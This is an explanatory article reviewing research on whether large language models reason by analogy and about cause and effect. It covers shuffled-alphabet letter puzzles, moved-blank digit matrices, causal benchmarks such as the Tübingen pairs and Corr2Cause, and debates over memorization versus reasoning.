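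A group of 121 undergraduates at the University of Washington did about as well on the altered problems as on the originals. GPT-3's accuracy fell on most types of problem even when only the step was bigger. When the alphabet was also shuffled, it scored below 10% on four of the six types but did about as well as before on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting. Hodel and West point out that these two never require a letter that isn't already in the string, and they take the model's scores on them as a sign that the new alphabet had not simply confused it.

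Hodel and West showed Webb the GPT-3 results before testing any people, and Webb objected that people would also find the altered problems much harder. The students' scores count against that prediction, but Hodel and West use the scores only to show that the problems were still reasonable. They argue that scoring lower than people can't disprove an ability, since adults outscore children on reasoning tasks that children can do.

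Their comprehension check is weaker than the one Wu and colleagues used for base 9. They gave GPT-3 the shuffled alphabet with ordinary one-step changes instead of asking a simple question about the new order. They concluded that it could handle the alphabet because it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on every type except predecessor, a threshold that a model could meet after losing two-thirds of its accuracy.

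### Swapping b and u

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, used alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and others made up of symbols instead of letters. Mitchell had previously worked with Hofstadter on computer models that solve these puzzles.

In one of the mildest versions, b and u swap places, so the alphabet begins a u c d and later runs r s t b v w. If the rule is to replace the last letter with its successor, r s t b becomes r s t v, because v now follows b. A solver that uses the ordinary alphabet answers r s t c. But a solver could also get the right answer by mistaking the b for a misprinted u, so q r s t is a better test. It becomes q r s b in the new alphabet and q r s u in the ordinary one.

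Many problems in this alphabet have the same answer as in the ordinary one. In the sample prompt that Lewis and Mitchell print, a u c d becomes a u c e, and the model has to change i j k l in the same way. The answer is i j k m in both alphabets. An average over all problems with two swapped letters will therefore understate how much the swap lowers accuracy on the problems it affects.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, later extended the study to harder letter strings and to two of Webb's other tests. On the simplest letter strings, averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75.4%, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35%. As more letters moved, people's accuracy stayed roughly constant while the models' accuracy fell, most steeply when symbols replaced the letters. The averages probably overstate the models' accuracy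 relative to people's, because symbols appeared in 40 of each model's 2,140 problems but in 268 of the 1,876 that people answered.

People also beat all three models on the ordinary alphabet, contrary to Webb's original result. GPT-3 scored about the same as it had for Webb, but the participants Lewis and Mitchell recruited and paid online did better than Webb's UCLA students on the simplest problems, so whether GPT-3 beats people at these problems depends on which people take the test.

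People coped well with an unfamiliar alphabet only when the rest of the problem was easy, and the contrast between people and models is much weaker on harder problems. With one generalization, such as doubled letters, people's average fell to 35.8%, compared with 27.1% for GPT-4. With three, people averaged 26% and GPT-4 averaged 19.5%. People also did substantially worse when a problem with one generalization used symbols.

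Lewis and Mitchell checked comprehension more strictly than Hodel and West did, by asking the models which letter comes after or before a given letter in each new alphabet. When the question involved a letter that had moved, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter 97% of the time. GPT-3 got 82% of the next letters right, and GPT-3.5 got 75% of the previous ones. So at least GPT-4 could read the new order, but it still got more than half of the analogies wrong.

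People and the models also made different kinds of errors. In Lewis and Mitchell's sample of errors on the simplest problems, 39% of people's errors followed an alternative rule that fitted the example, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. Both models sometimes used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt, which turns r s t b into r s t c, but very few people did. If answers that followed an alternative rule counted as right, people's score would rise from about 75% to 85% and GPT-4's from about 45% to 57%, so accepting only one answer explains little of the gap.

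### A moved blank and reordered stories

Lewis and Mitchell changed the digit matrices in two ways. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to people or models, which supports Webb's view that the models had picked up the pattern, not just facts about numbers. Moving the empty cell away from the bottom right corner made a large difference only to the models.

| Solver | Original | Symbols for digits | Blank moved |
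|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 79% | 48% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 79.2% | 47.7% |

GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a simple grid, so it could probably interpret the layout. When the blank is in the bottom right corner, the answer is also the next item in the text, which these models are trained to predict. That may be why they did so well on the original version. Webb and colleagues had been sure that GPT-3 had never been exposed to problems of this type, since they had designed the test themselves. The results with the moved blank show that a model can do well on new problems using a method that works only for one layout.

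The story problems test whether a solver matches stories by the causes of events rather than by their characters. In one problem, a mule named Julius finds some pears, suspects they are rotten and wants to check, but can't reach them. In the analogous story, Cindy suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to find out, but can't afford them. In the other, she wants the records, can't afford them, and then consoles herself by deciding that they are probably boring. Both stories about Cindy have the same events, but only the first has the same causes as the story about Julius.

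GPT-4 chose the right story in all 18 problems when that story came first and in 13 of 18 when it came second. People scored 78% in both orders. Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the right story often followed the original story sentence by sentence, so they rewrote it to remove the resemblance. GPT-4's score fell from 86% to 72%, and people's fell from 78% to 70%. The order clearly affected GPT-4, but 18 problems are too few to show that the rewriting lowered its score more than people's. GPT-4 also scored no worse than people overall on either version.

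### Counting as the explanation

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in April 2024 with *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, before Lewis and Mitchell had published their results on digit matrices and stories. PNAS Nexus published a revised version of the reply in May 2025.

In the preprint, Webb and colleagues first argue that Hodel and West misunderstood the original materials. Hodel and West had argued that the problems might resemble material on the web, but Webb and colleagues had created from scratch both the digit matrices and the problems that transfer a change from letters to words like "cold" and "warm". They consider it implausible that anything very similar was online before their study. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that GPT-3 had memorized the problems, but it doesn't address the broader worry about narrow methods,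 as the later test with a moved blank showed.

Their main argument is that the shuffled-alphabet problems require a solver to convert each letter into its position in the list, which takes precise counting, and that language models are known to count badly. In the terms used earlier, counting is an auxiliary demand, so GPT-4 might fail these problems even if it can reason by analogy.

On these problems, GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could write and run computer code, and much worse than people when it couldn't. The comparison group was 196 people recruited online, of whom 99 worked on problems with one-step changes and 97 on problems with two-step changes.

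The people in this experiment did significantly worse with two-step changes, averaging 51.5%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people handle unfamiliar alphabets without difficulty. Hodel and West's students had done about equally well on their two-step problems and the originals, so the results from the two groups of people don't agree well either.

The preprint's comparison was flawed because the two versions of GPT-4 had different instructions. The version without code had to give only its answer, while the version with code usually also wrote out its reasoning. In the published article, Webb and colleagues added two controls. GPT-4 without code did somewhat better when allowed to reason step by step, but still significantly worse than people and GPT-4 with code. When the version with code was told not to use it, it scored 22.5%, almost the same as the 21.7% of the version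 without code, so the gain came from running code.

Hodel and West had posted their problems online before GPT-4's training data ended, so the model might have seen them. To check, Webb and colleagues shuffled the alphabet again. GPT-4 with code did nearly as well on the new problems, which makes memorization an unlikely explanation.

### What GPT-4 left to the code

The reply works only if the code did the counting and GPT-4 did the rest. The preprint includes one complete response that can be used to check this. The problem in that response uses a shuffled alphabet in which q a h v becomes q a h m, and GPT-4 has to change k w b f in the same way.

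GPT-4 first wrote code to look up the position of every letter in the first pair of strings. Counting from zero, the program returned 12, 13, 14, 15 for the first string and 12, 13, 14, 17 for the second. GPT-4 then stated in words that the first three letters stay the same and the last one moves two places. It then wrote code that added 2 to the position of f and returned the letter there, giving the correct answer, k w b t.

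The code did slightly more than convert letters into positions, since it also added the 2 and put the answer together. But GPT-4 identified the rule and wrote the instructions for looking up the positions and applying the rule, none of which the prompt had suggested. If analogy means finding what changed in one case and making the corresponding change in another, GPT-4 did the analogy in this example.

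However, GPT-4 solved an easier analogy than the one in the prompt. After the conversion, 12, 13, 14, 15 becomes 12, 13, 14, 17, and the task is to change 3, 4, 5, 6. This removes the unfamiliar order, but the alphabet was shuffled to test whether a model can work with one. Webb and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that people also solve hard problems by restating them in a familiar form, and that analogy is meant to map the unfamiliar onto the familiar. Their reply defends GPT-4's ingenuity well, but it also implies that the model needed the familiar form.

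The results for each type of problem are less impressive than the overall match with people. The table shows how many of ten problems GPT-4 solved with code, calculated from the error counts in the preprint.

| Change | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 | 1 |
| Successor | 10 | 9 |
| Predecessor | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Fix the sequence | 0 | 0 |
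| Sort | 3 | 3 |
| All types (out of 60) | 40 | 30 |

GPT-4 did well on problems where the letters' positions lead directly to the answer and badly on those that required fixing or sorting a sequence. Some of its errors are defensible. In one sorting problem, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, which puts the letters in the order of the shuffled alphabet but also just swaps the second and fourth letters. A solver that applies the swap to h r q a j answers h a q r j instead of the intended j r q a h. Webb and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 errors in fixing sequences and 6 of the 14 in sorting followed a valid alternative rule, though usually a less abstract one than intended.

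The nine failures at extending a sequence by two steps have a different cause. GPT-4 didn't use code to measure the step in the example and answered as if it were a step of one. Webb and colleagues see this as further evidence that GPT-4 can't count without help. But GPT-4 could have run the code, so it may instead have applied the usual rule without detecting that the example broke it.

### Whether the puzzles require counting

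Lewis and Mitchell reject the premise that solving these problems requires knowing each letter's numerical position in the alphabet. In their example, b f z t becomes b f z n in the shuffled alphabet, and the solver has to change p d i c in the same way. The solver can see that n comes right after t in the list and then find the letter right after c, which is s, without needing to know that b is the sixth letter and p the twenty-first. Lewis and Mitchell add that counting positions goes against the spirit of the puzzles, which Hofstadter and Mitchell had designed so that "arithmetical operations such as addition and multiplication play no role".

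The comprehension check supports them for one-step problems, since GPT-4 could almost always name the next letter. However, Webb and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with this. When they gave GPT-4 two letters at most two places apart in the shuffled alphabet and asked for the interval between them, it was right only 10.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing among the possible intervals.

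These findings are compatible because the two questions test different skills. GPT-4 could name n as the letter after t, but when given t and n, it apparently could not work out that they were one step apart. A solver needs the second skill at the start of every successor problem, to see what changed in the example. Webb and colleagues count it as a preliminary to the analogy, while Lewis and Mitchell think the problem is meant to test whether the solver understands what "successor" means in a new order. More experiments of the same kind won't settle this disagreement, because it is about whether that step is part of the analogy.

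Lewis and Mitchell have the stronger case on one-step problems, where the solver can read the relation straight off the printed alphabet without counting. Webb and colleagues have a better case on two-step problems, which do require counting and which the people in their study also found harder. Either way, counting doesn't explain why GPT-4's accuracy fell by 33 percentage points when the blank in a digit matrix was moved, since that change requires no extra counting. The published reply doesn't discuss this result.

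### Children, adults and four models

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, directly tested whether trouble finding letters in a list explains the failures. They gave short letter-string problems to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models. Each problem came in three versions, one with the ordinary alphabet, one with the Greek alphabet and one with a list of symbols such as \*, @ and %. They told the children that the unfamiliar characters were a secret code.

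| Solver | Ordinary alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o, Llama and Claude scored higher than the children on the ordinary alphabet, but all four models scored lower than the children on the symbols. The children's scores didn't fall when the characters changed, which makes this pattern more informative than a simple ranking.

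Stevenson and colleagues then showed the models each list and asked which character came one or two places before or after another. If the models failed the analogies only because they couldn't work out positions in the list, those that answered these questions well should also have kept their analogy scores. Claude 3.5 answered about equally well for all three lists, but its analogy score fell from 68% to 46%. GPT-4o answered well for the ordinary and Greek alphabets, but its analogy score fell by 22 points between them. Llama fits the explanation better, because it had trouble with the symbols on both tasks. Difficulty with positions therefore accounts for some but not all of the failures.

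Another check tested each rule separately. The models could repeat a character in any of the lists, which requires no knowledge of the order. With symbols, they had trouble moving back one place or forward two, though some could move forward one. Stevenson and colleagues connect this to training to predict what comes next, which gives a model far more practice going forward than back.

The models lost some marks for literal answers. If a b becomes a c c, the intended change turns g h into g i i, but a solver may copy the letters and answer g c c. GPT-4o gave such answers 13% of the time and Gemma 21%, while the children and adults never did. Unlike the children, the models also had to answer within ten tokens, so they could not work through the list in writing.

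### Five newer models on the shuffled alphabet

At least one reasoning model now solves the disputed problems almost perfectly. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (November 2026), Long, Xu and Parhi gave five models 1,200 problems each in Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet. Their description of the setup does not mention code execution.

| Model | One step | Two steps | Weakest type with two steps |
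|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 99.2% | 97.3% | Extend the sequence, 93% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% | Fix the sequence, 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76% | Sort, 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% | Fix the sequence, 3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% | Fix the sequence, 7% |

The people in Webb's study averaged 51.5% on the two-step problems, and GPT-5.4 scored nearly twice that. Three other models also beat the human average, and only GLM-5.3 fell below it. The failure that Hodel and West found in GPT-3 is thus no longer a general limit of language models, though some still show it. GPT-5.4's score on one-step problems rose from 89.3% at low reasoning effort to 99.2% at high effort.

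This result doesn't show who was right about GPT-4. A model that writes at length can number the letters of the alphabet and work with the numbers, as GPT-4 did with code, or look up each neighboring letter, as Lewis and Mitchell describe. Long and colleagues measured accuracy and response time but did not analyze how the models reached their answers.

The very low scores on fixing sequences need the same caution as GPT-4's. For example, if b f g h i becomes e f g h i in the ordinary alphabet, the intended answer for h i r k l is h i j k l, which repairs the sequence. But "replace the first letter with e" also fits the example and gives e i r k l. Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer and did not check how many errors followed another rule. Qwen may therefore have scored 3% because it found no rule or because it consistently preferred a different one.

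Long and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They used only one shuffled alphabet and no problems that combine several changes. They ran only GPT-5.4 at more than one level of effort and left the other models at their providers' default settings, so the ranking may partly reflect how much computation each model used. The human average comes from the earlier study. The comparison includes no models from Anthropic or Google.

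Any of the five models could also have been trained on Hodel and West's alphabet and problems, which had been online for about three years by November 2026. GPT-5.4's near-perfect score would be more convincing on a newly shuffled alphabet, which takes seconds to make. Webb and colleagues did this check on GPT-4 with code in 2024, but Long and colleagues did not do it on the newer models.

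## Cause-and-effect questions whose answers may be in the training text

Letter-string puzzles require so little knowledge that shuffling the alphabet makes them unfamiliar. Cause-and-effect questions are harder to separate from a model's training text, because people have written so much about what causes what. A model can get such a question right by working out the answer or by repeating what somebody wrote, and a test on familiar topics can't show which it did.

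### Naming the cause without seeing the data

In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Emre Kıcıman and colleagues claimed that GPT-4 beat earlier methods at identifying which of two named variables causes the other. They also reported that it did well on counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different, and on judging what caused an event. The first claim is based on the Tübingen pairs, 108 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, with measurements of both. Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues report in *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) that GPT models got up to 96% of the pairs right, and they reproduced the finding when they repeated the test.

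The earlier methods had to work from the measurements, which is much harder. Suppose a table lists the altitude *X* and temperature *Y* of many towns. A statistician can describe the table as P(*X*)P(*Y* | *X*), as if altitude determined temperature, or as P(*Y*)P(*X* | *Y*), as if temperature determined altitude. Both descriptions fit equally well (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025, *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*), so a method that uses only the table needs extra assumptions to choose between them.

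GPT-4 could tell that altitude affects temperature from the names of the two variables, without seeing any measurements, because many people have written that it gets colder higher up. *Enhancing Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) shows how much such answers depend on the names. GPT-4 Turbo had to identify causes in nine data sets, sometimes without the data and sometimes without informative names. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.69 with both, 0.70 without the data and 0.24 without the names. Random guessing averaged 0.25. The model therefore got almost nothing from the measurements, and its advantage over statistical methods came from information that those methods didn't have.

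### Checks for memorized data sets

Kıcıman and colleagues checked whether the Tübingen pairs were in the training data by giving GPT-3.5 the beginning of each row in the data set's list of pairs and asking for the rest. It filled in 58% of the missing cells and 19% of the rows correctly, according to *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023). The list was therefore probably in the training data. But GPT-3.5 chose the right causal direction far more often than it could recite the row, so recall doesn't explain most of its score.

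The check can't rule out that the model read the answers elsewhere, since a model can learn that altitude affects temperature without seeing the Tübingen list. A model might also guess a cause from what the variable names mean, which falls between reciting an answer and reasoning from evidence. *DMCD* (2026), which describes a system that combines a language model with statistical tests, reports no sign that its model had memorized the test answers and attributes the system's success to such guesses.

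Srivastava and colleagues tested whether a model had memorized published causal graphs, diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect. They gave the model a graph's name and a list of its variables, and asked it to supply all the arrows. Its F1 score, which is 1 if the model names every correct arrow and no others, was 1 on three small, widely used graphs called Asia, Cancer and Earthquake, and between 0.36 and 0.49 on three larger ones.

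However, a model doesn't always use a graph it can recite. In the Earthquake graph, a burglary or an earthquake sets off an alarm, and two neighbors, John and Mary, may then call. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) asked GPT-4 about these variables one pair at a time, and GPT-4 replied that it had no information about who John and Mary were. The questions didn't name the data set, which may be why the model didn't reproduce the graph. Contamination therefore makes a high score suspect but doesn't establish how the model got it.

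### The causal parrots argument

Zečević and colleagues argue that language models "are not causal", however many causal questions they answer correctly. Their argument has four steps:

1. Observations alone, however many there are, can't establish what would happen if somebody intervened. That also requires causal assumptions.
2. Texts often state causal facts outright. For a program that learns from text, such a statement is just another observation, but it contains the answer to a question about an intervention.
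3. Training rewards a model for predicting these statements, so it learns to repeat them, including false ones.
4. When a model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the answer was in its training text and repeating it reduced its prediction error.

They illustrate the first two steps with the finding that countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, probably because richer countries have more of both. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. A rich country has a 50% chance of eating a lot of chocolate and, independently, a 50% chance of having many laureates, while poor countries have neither. A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, but half of those that eat a lot of chocolate do, because they are all rich. If governments made everybody eat more chocolate, the share of countries with many laureates would still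 be a quarter. A reader can't work this out from the consumption and prize figures alone, but can from a sentence stating that wealth explains both.

The first three steps are convincing, but they show only that a model *could* answer by repeating what it has read. The fourth is a conjecture, as Zečević and colleagues acknowledge. To prove it, they would have to find the sources of the causal facts in the training data and show that repeating those facts was the best way to reduce the prediction error. They consider this infeasible or at least extremely difficult.

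One of Zečević and colleagues' own experiments counts against the idea that language models only repeat causal facts from their training text. They told models that one thing causes a second and the second causes a third, then asked whether the first causes the third. Some questions broke the chain, so the answer was no. Six questions used only invented words such as "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". GPT-3 got none of them right and GPT-4 got all six. No training text states what a Quab causes, so GPT-4 can't have been repeating a fact about it. It may well have learned from text how such chains work, but applying that to new words is more than repeating. GPT-4's only two mistakes were among the nine questions that included familiar things such as melting poles, and Zečević and colleagues attribute them to the model's use of outside knowledge.

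*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) reports that models did no better on causal statements that had been in their training data than on ones that hadn't. This result also doesn't fit the idea that models simply repeat their training text, but it is weaker evidence. The study divided statements only into seen and unseen, and a model may not retain a sentence it was trained on only once.

Zečević and colleagues have a stronger case against treating a high score on the Tübingen pairs as evidence that a model understands causes. The collection's creators don't guarantee that all its answers are correct, and some pairs are obscure, such as the week of a measurement and the protein content of a cow's milk.

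### What recalled knowledge is worth

People usually answer such questions from memory too. Zečević and colleagues themselves remark that most people recall that it is colder higher up, without consulting measurements. Scientists also rely on what they have read when they draw a causal graph, and a model can save them work by supplying the well-known arrows. Srivastava and colleagues, who include Amit Sharma, a co-author of Kıcıman's study, say this is true even of a model that has only memorized scientific facts. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) similarly argues that the causal knowledge in text is often enough to mimic human causal reasoning.

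This is a good defense of using the models, but anyone who makes it accepts much of what the critics say about the evidence. A scientist is supposed to know what to do when the books contain no answer, and questions about altitude can't test whether a model knows this, because their answers may be in its training text.

### Seeing and doing

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, found that familiar questions made the model look better than it was. They gave GPT-3 twelve short problems from psychology, several of them famous. It answered six correctly and made common human mistakes on the other six. When the problems were changed slightly, it made mistakes that people wouldn't make. In one altered problem, 15% of a city's cabs were blue and 85% were green. GPT-3 put the probability that a cab in an accident was black at 20%, although none of the cabs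 were black.

One causal problem involved four pills, two of which could each kill a person on their own. GPT-3 correctly answered questions such as whether a man who died after taking two of the pills could have died without one of them. When Binz and Schulz replaced the pills with objects that switch on a machine, GPT-3 got some of the questions wrong and contradicted itself. The altered problem is a rewording variant because it requires the same reasoning.

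Like Ullman's edits, these were a few hand-picked examples, and not all are fair tests. One changed a well-known puzzle so that "the bat" costs a dollar more than "the bat". GPT-3 gave the usual wrong answer for the price of the ball, but many people would assume a misprint and answer the original question.

A more systematic experiment tested whether GPT-3 could distinguish observing something from bringing it about. The prompt listed which of three substances, A, B and C, were present in each of 20 wine casks. In one version, GPT-3 was also told that A tends to produce both B and C. Someone who *finds* B in a new cask should then expect A, and therefore C, while *adding* B by hand gives no information about either. In the other version, B produces A, which produces C, so adding B should make C just as likely as finding B does.

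GPT-3 made the same predictions in both versions. Its answers about adding B were correct in the first version, but they didn't change when the causes did, so Binz and Schulz think it was right by accident. The second version works like an answer-changing edit. Without it, GPT-3's correct answers would have looked like causal reasoning.

Kasetty and colleagues extended this research to GPT-4 in 2024, using random letters as variable names. The prompt stated all the causes, and the model had to decide whether one variable could still affect another after someone fixed the value of either one or of a third. GPT-4 Turbo was right at least 93% of the time on every type of problem, while GPT-3.5 ranged from 36% to 87%. These problems are easier than the ones Jin (2024) developed in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, which give only correlations and ask for the causes.

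Other tests used real cause-and-effect pairs from the Tübingen collection, with interventions that cut the known connection. For example, altitude no longer affects the temperature of a room if a thermostat holds it constant. A model that only repeats known facts should do worse on these questions than on ones that use random letters as names. GPT-4 showed no significant drop, although each result comes from only 15 choices of names.

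### Fresh events and new graphs

Another way to prevent a model from repeating an answer is to ask about events that happened after its training ended. Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote multiple-choice questions about causes and effects in news published after January 1, 2024. All four models they tested did clearly worse on these questions than on older causal tests. Claude 3 Opus scored below 70% on the hard set, and Llama 2 7B got about half right.

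Chi and colleagues conclude that the models can only retrieve causal knowledge, not derive it. But the hard set also includes misleading false causes by design, so its questions may have been harder as well as newer. Questions written the same way about older news would have distinguished between the two explanations.

Srivastava and colleagues found a similar drop with causal graphs. A method that asks a language model about the arrows step by step scored an F1 of 0.93 on the old Asia graph and 0.54 on a graph of Alzheimer's disease from a recent study. Here too, difficulty may account for part of the drop, since the five experts who contributed to the Alzheimer's graph disagreed considerably. The graph includes every arrow that at least two of them agreed on. The 0.54 is better than it looks, because the memorization test found no sign that the model could recite this graph. It presumably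 got about half of the arrows from general knowledge about age, brain volume and the other variables. Combining the model's guesses with a statistical method raised the score to 0.67.

### Invented variables and false premises

News stories still contain familiar kinds of events, so Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, replaced the variable names with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig". They tested more than 20 models on problems in which either of two independent causes can produce the same effect, and compared the models with 48 students who had answered the versions with ordinary names.

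In such problems, one cause can explain the other away. If the grass is wet, rain is a likely cause, but it becomes less likely once we learn that the sprinkler was on. Dettki and colleagues measured this by assuming the effect had occurred and subtracting the probability of one cause when the other is present from its probability when the other is absent. The difference was about 0.1 for the students. It was much larger for most models, and therefore closer to what probability theory requires.

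They also fitted each model's answers to a formula in which the effect has probability 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *m*<sub>2</sub>) when both causes are present. The strengths of the causes are *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub>, and *b* is the chance that the effect occurs without either. The average strength minus *b* measures how strictly a model relies on the stated causes. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this difference was close to 1, the maximum, and hardly changed when random strings replaced the names or when irrelevant sentences were added to the problem. Irrelevant text made many other models explain away less, but asking them to reason step by step largely reversed this.

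Gemini's training text can't have contained anything about u8jzPde0Ig, so the model's consistency is good evidence that it was applying the stated causal structure. That consistency doesn't show that Gemini was more accurate than the students, because the problems gave no probabilities and so had no single right answer. The students may have been sensible to allow for causes the problems didn't mention.

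Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) report in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* that stories that contradict common knowledge are harder for language models. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 (in thinking mode) a premise followed by a yes-or-no question.

| Premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats common knowledge | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
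| Adds something new | Heavy rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts common knowledge | Heavy rain causes deserts to expand. Does it help cacti grow? | about 50% |

The last result is hard to interpret because the right answer is debatable. Guessing would score 50%, so even a recent reasoning model appears to fail completely. The right answer is presumably yes, because cacti grow in deserts, but a reader who accepts that rain makes deserts expand can't know what else is different in such a world. The question was whether one event would "logically" cause the other, but the direct version of the prompt also included an instruction to "extrapolate beyond the given context", which encourages a less strict reading. Yamin and colleagues report no human scores and no comprehension check, so their result could reflect either faulty reasoning or a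 different reading of the question.

GPT-4 had earlier done much better on Wu and colleagues' logic problems with premises that contradict common sense, but those problems stated every premise the model needed. To answer the cactus question, a model must set aside its knowledge about rain and deserts while still using its knowledge about deserts and cacti.

Yamin and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on an invented network of facts to see whether they could learn to combine a new premise with stored facts. Models trained on false premises only in a later round often learned to repeat whatever the premise mentioned, and they never became good at ignoring irrelevant premises. Models trained on such examples from the start reached nearly 100% even on their worst type of question. Chi and colleagues had argued that next-token training makes it hard for a model to get beyond retrieving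 causal knowledge. These small models were also trained by prediction, and they learned to combine new premises with stored facts when their training data included examples of doing so.

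## Inferring causation from correlation with renamed variables

Invented names stop a model from repeating what it has read about the variables, but the prompts in those experiments still stated what causes what. Scientists often know only which things vary together and have to work out which causal explanations remain possible. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, built a test of this problem called Corr2Cause. Each question lists the correlations among a few variables named A, B, C and so on, and then gives a causal statement such as "A directly causes C". The model has to judge whether the statement follows from the list. Because the variables are only letters, the model can't rely on knowledge about real ones such as altitude or rain.

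### Which causal graphs fit the correlations

Two variables are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. They are conditionally independent if this becomes true once a third variable is known. Suppose ice cream sales and swimming pool attendance are correlated only because both depend on the temperature. Among days with the same temperature, sales then give no information about attendance.

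Causal graphs with different arrows from cause to effect can produce the same pattern of correlations and independences, so a causal statement follows from the pattern only if it is true in every graph that fits. Corr2Cause rules out hidden causes by calling the variables "a closed system", and it assumes that no two influences cancel out exactly.

In the first case, A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. A's correlation with C can't come through B, so A and C must be directly linked, and so must B and C. If the arrows ran A → C → B, A would affect B through C and the two would be correlated. They would also be correlated if both arrows were reversed, or if C caused both A and B. Only A → C ← B is left, so "A directly causes C" is valid. In an example from Jin and colleagues, A is eating junk food, B is watching television and C is obesity.

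In the second case, all three variables are correlated, but A and C become independent once B is known. Three graphs fit: A → B → C, A ← B ← C, and A ← B → C. A causes B in only the first, so "A directly causes B" is not a valid inference, although it may be true. If A is ice cream sales, B the temperature and C pool attendance, common sense rules out the first two graphs, because neither selling ice cream nor swimming warms the air. When the variables are only letters, the answer has to be inferred from the pattern of correlation and independence alone.

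### Generated questions and near-chance scores

Jin and colleagues generated all 6,325 possible graphs with two to six variables, counting graphs that differ only in their letters as one. A program sorted them into 2,376 groups, each made up of the graphs that imply the same correlations and independences, and described each group's pattern in English. It then made six statements about every pair of variables, A and B: A directly causes B, B directly causes A, A indirectly causes B, B indirectly causes A, they have a common cause, and they have a common effect. A statement counts as valid only if it holds in every graph in the group.

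This produced 207,972 questions, about 19% of which have valid statements. More than 95% of the questions have six variables. Only 3 of the 90 questions with three variables have valid statements, and all 3 come from the A → C ← B pattern.

In the test set, about 85% of the statements are invalid, so a program that rejects everything is right 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore use the F1 score, given here on a scale from 0 to 100. It combines precision *P*, the share of accepted statements that really are valid, with recall *R*, the share of valid statements that the model accepts:

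F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A program that rejects everything has an F1 score of 0. One that accepts everything has a recall of 100% but a precision of 15%, which gives an F1 of about 26.

None of the 17 models that Jin and colleagues tested without special training did much better than that. BART MNLI, a small, older model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored highest, at 33.4. GPT-4 scored 29.1. GPT-3.5 scored 21.7, or 25.4 when given worked examples and asked to think step by step. The study's random baseline of 20.4 makes these scores look slightly better than they are. Jin and colleagues describe the baseline as a 50–50 guess, which would score about 23, but its precision and recall imply that it accepted only about a third of the statements.

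GPT-4's score combines two opposite tendencies. It rejected every statement that one variable directly causes another, but it accepted all the valid statements that two variables have a common cause and, by the study's figures, about 85% of the invalid ones. Someone who knew only the slogan that correlation is not causation might answer this way, attributing every correlation to a common cause. That person would be right to reject "A directly causes B" in the second case above but wrong to reject "A directly causes C" in the first.

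The study had no human participants. Most people have never learned to infer causes from a list of independences, and the six-variable lists average over 400 tokens, so untrained people might do badly too.

### What fine-tuning taught

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned 17 models (trained them further on examples of one task) using 205,734 questions with answers. Scores rose sharply, to 94.7 for the best model. To find out what the models had learned, the researchers tried two rewording variants of the test questions, without training the models further. One paraphrased the questions, for example by replacing "A directly causes B" with "A directly affects B". The other renamed the variables by reversing the alphabet, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X.

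| Fine-tuned model | Original F1 | Paraphrased | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.7 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT2-Large | 94.3 | 56.0 | 32.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.9 | 52.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.5 | 65.0 | 47.0 |
| BERT-Base | 69.3 | 61.1 | 35.2 |

GPT2-Large's score fell by 62.3 points when the variables were renamed, which left it only slightly above a program that accepts everything. Jin and colleagues report that the largest drop from paraphrasing was 39.29 points, for RoBERTa-Large MNLI, but in their own figures LLaMA2-7B dropped by 40.68.

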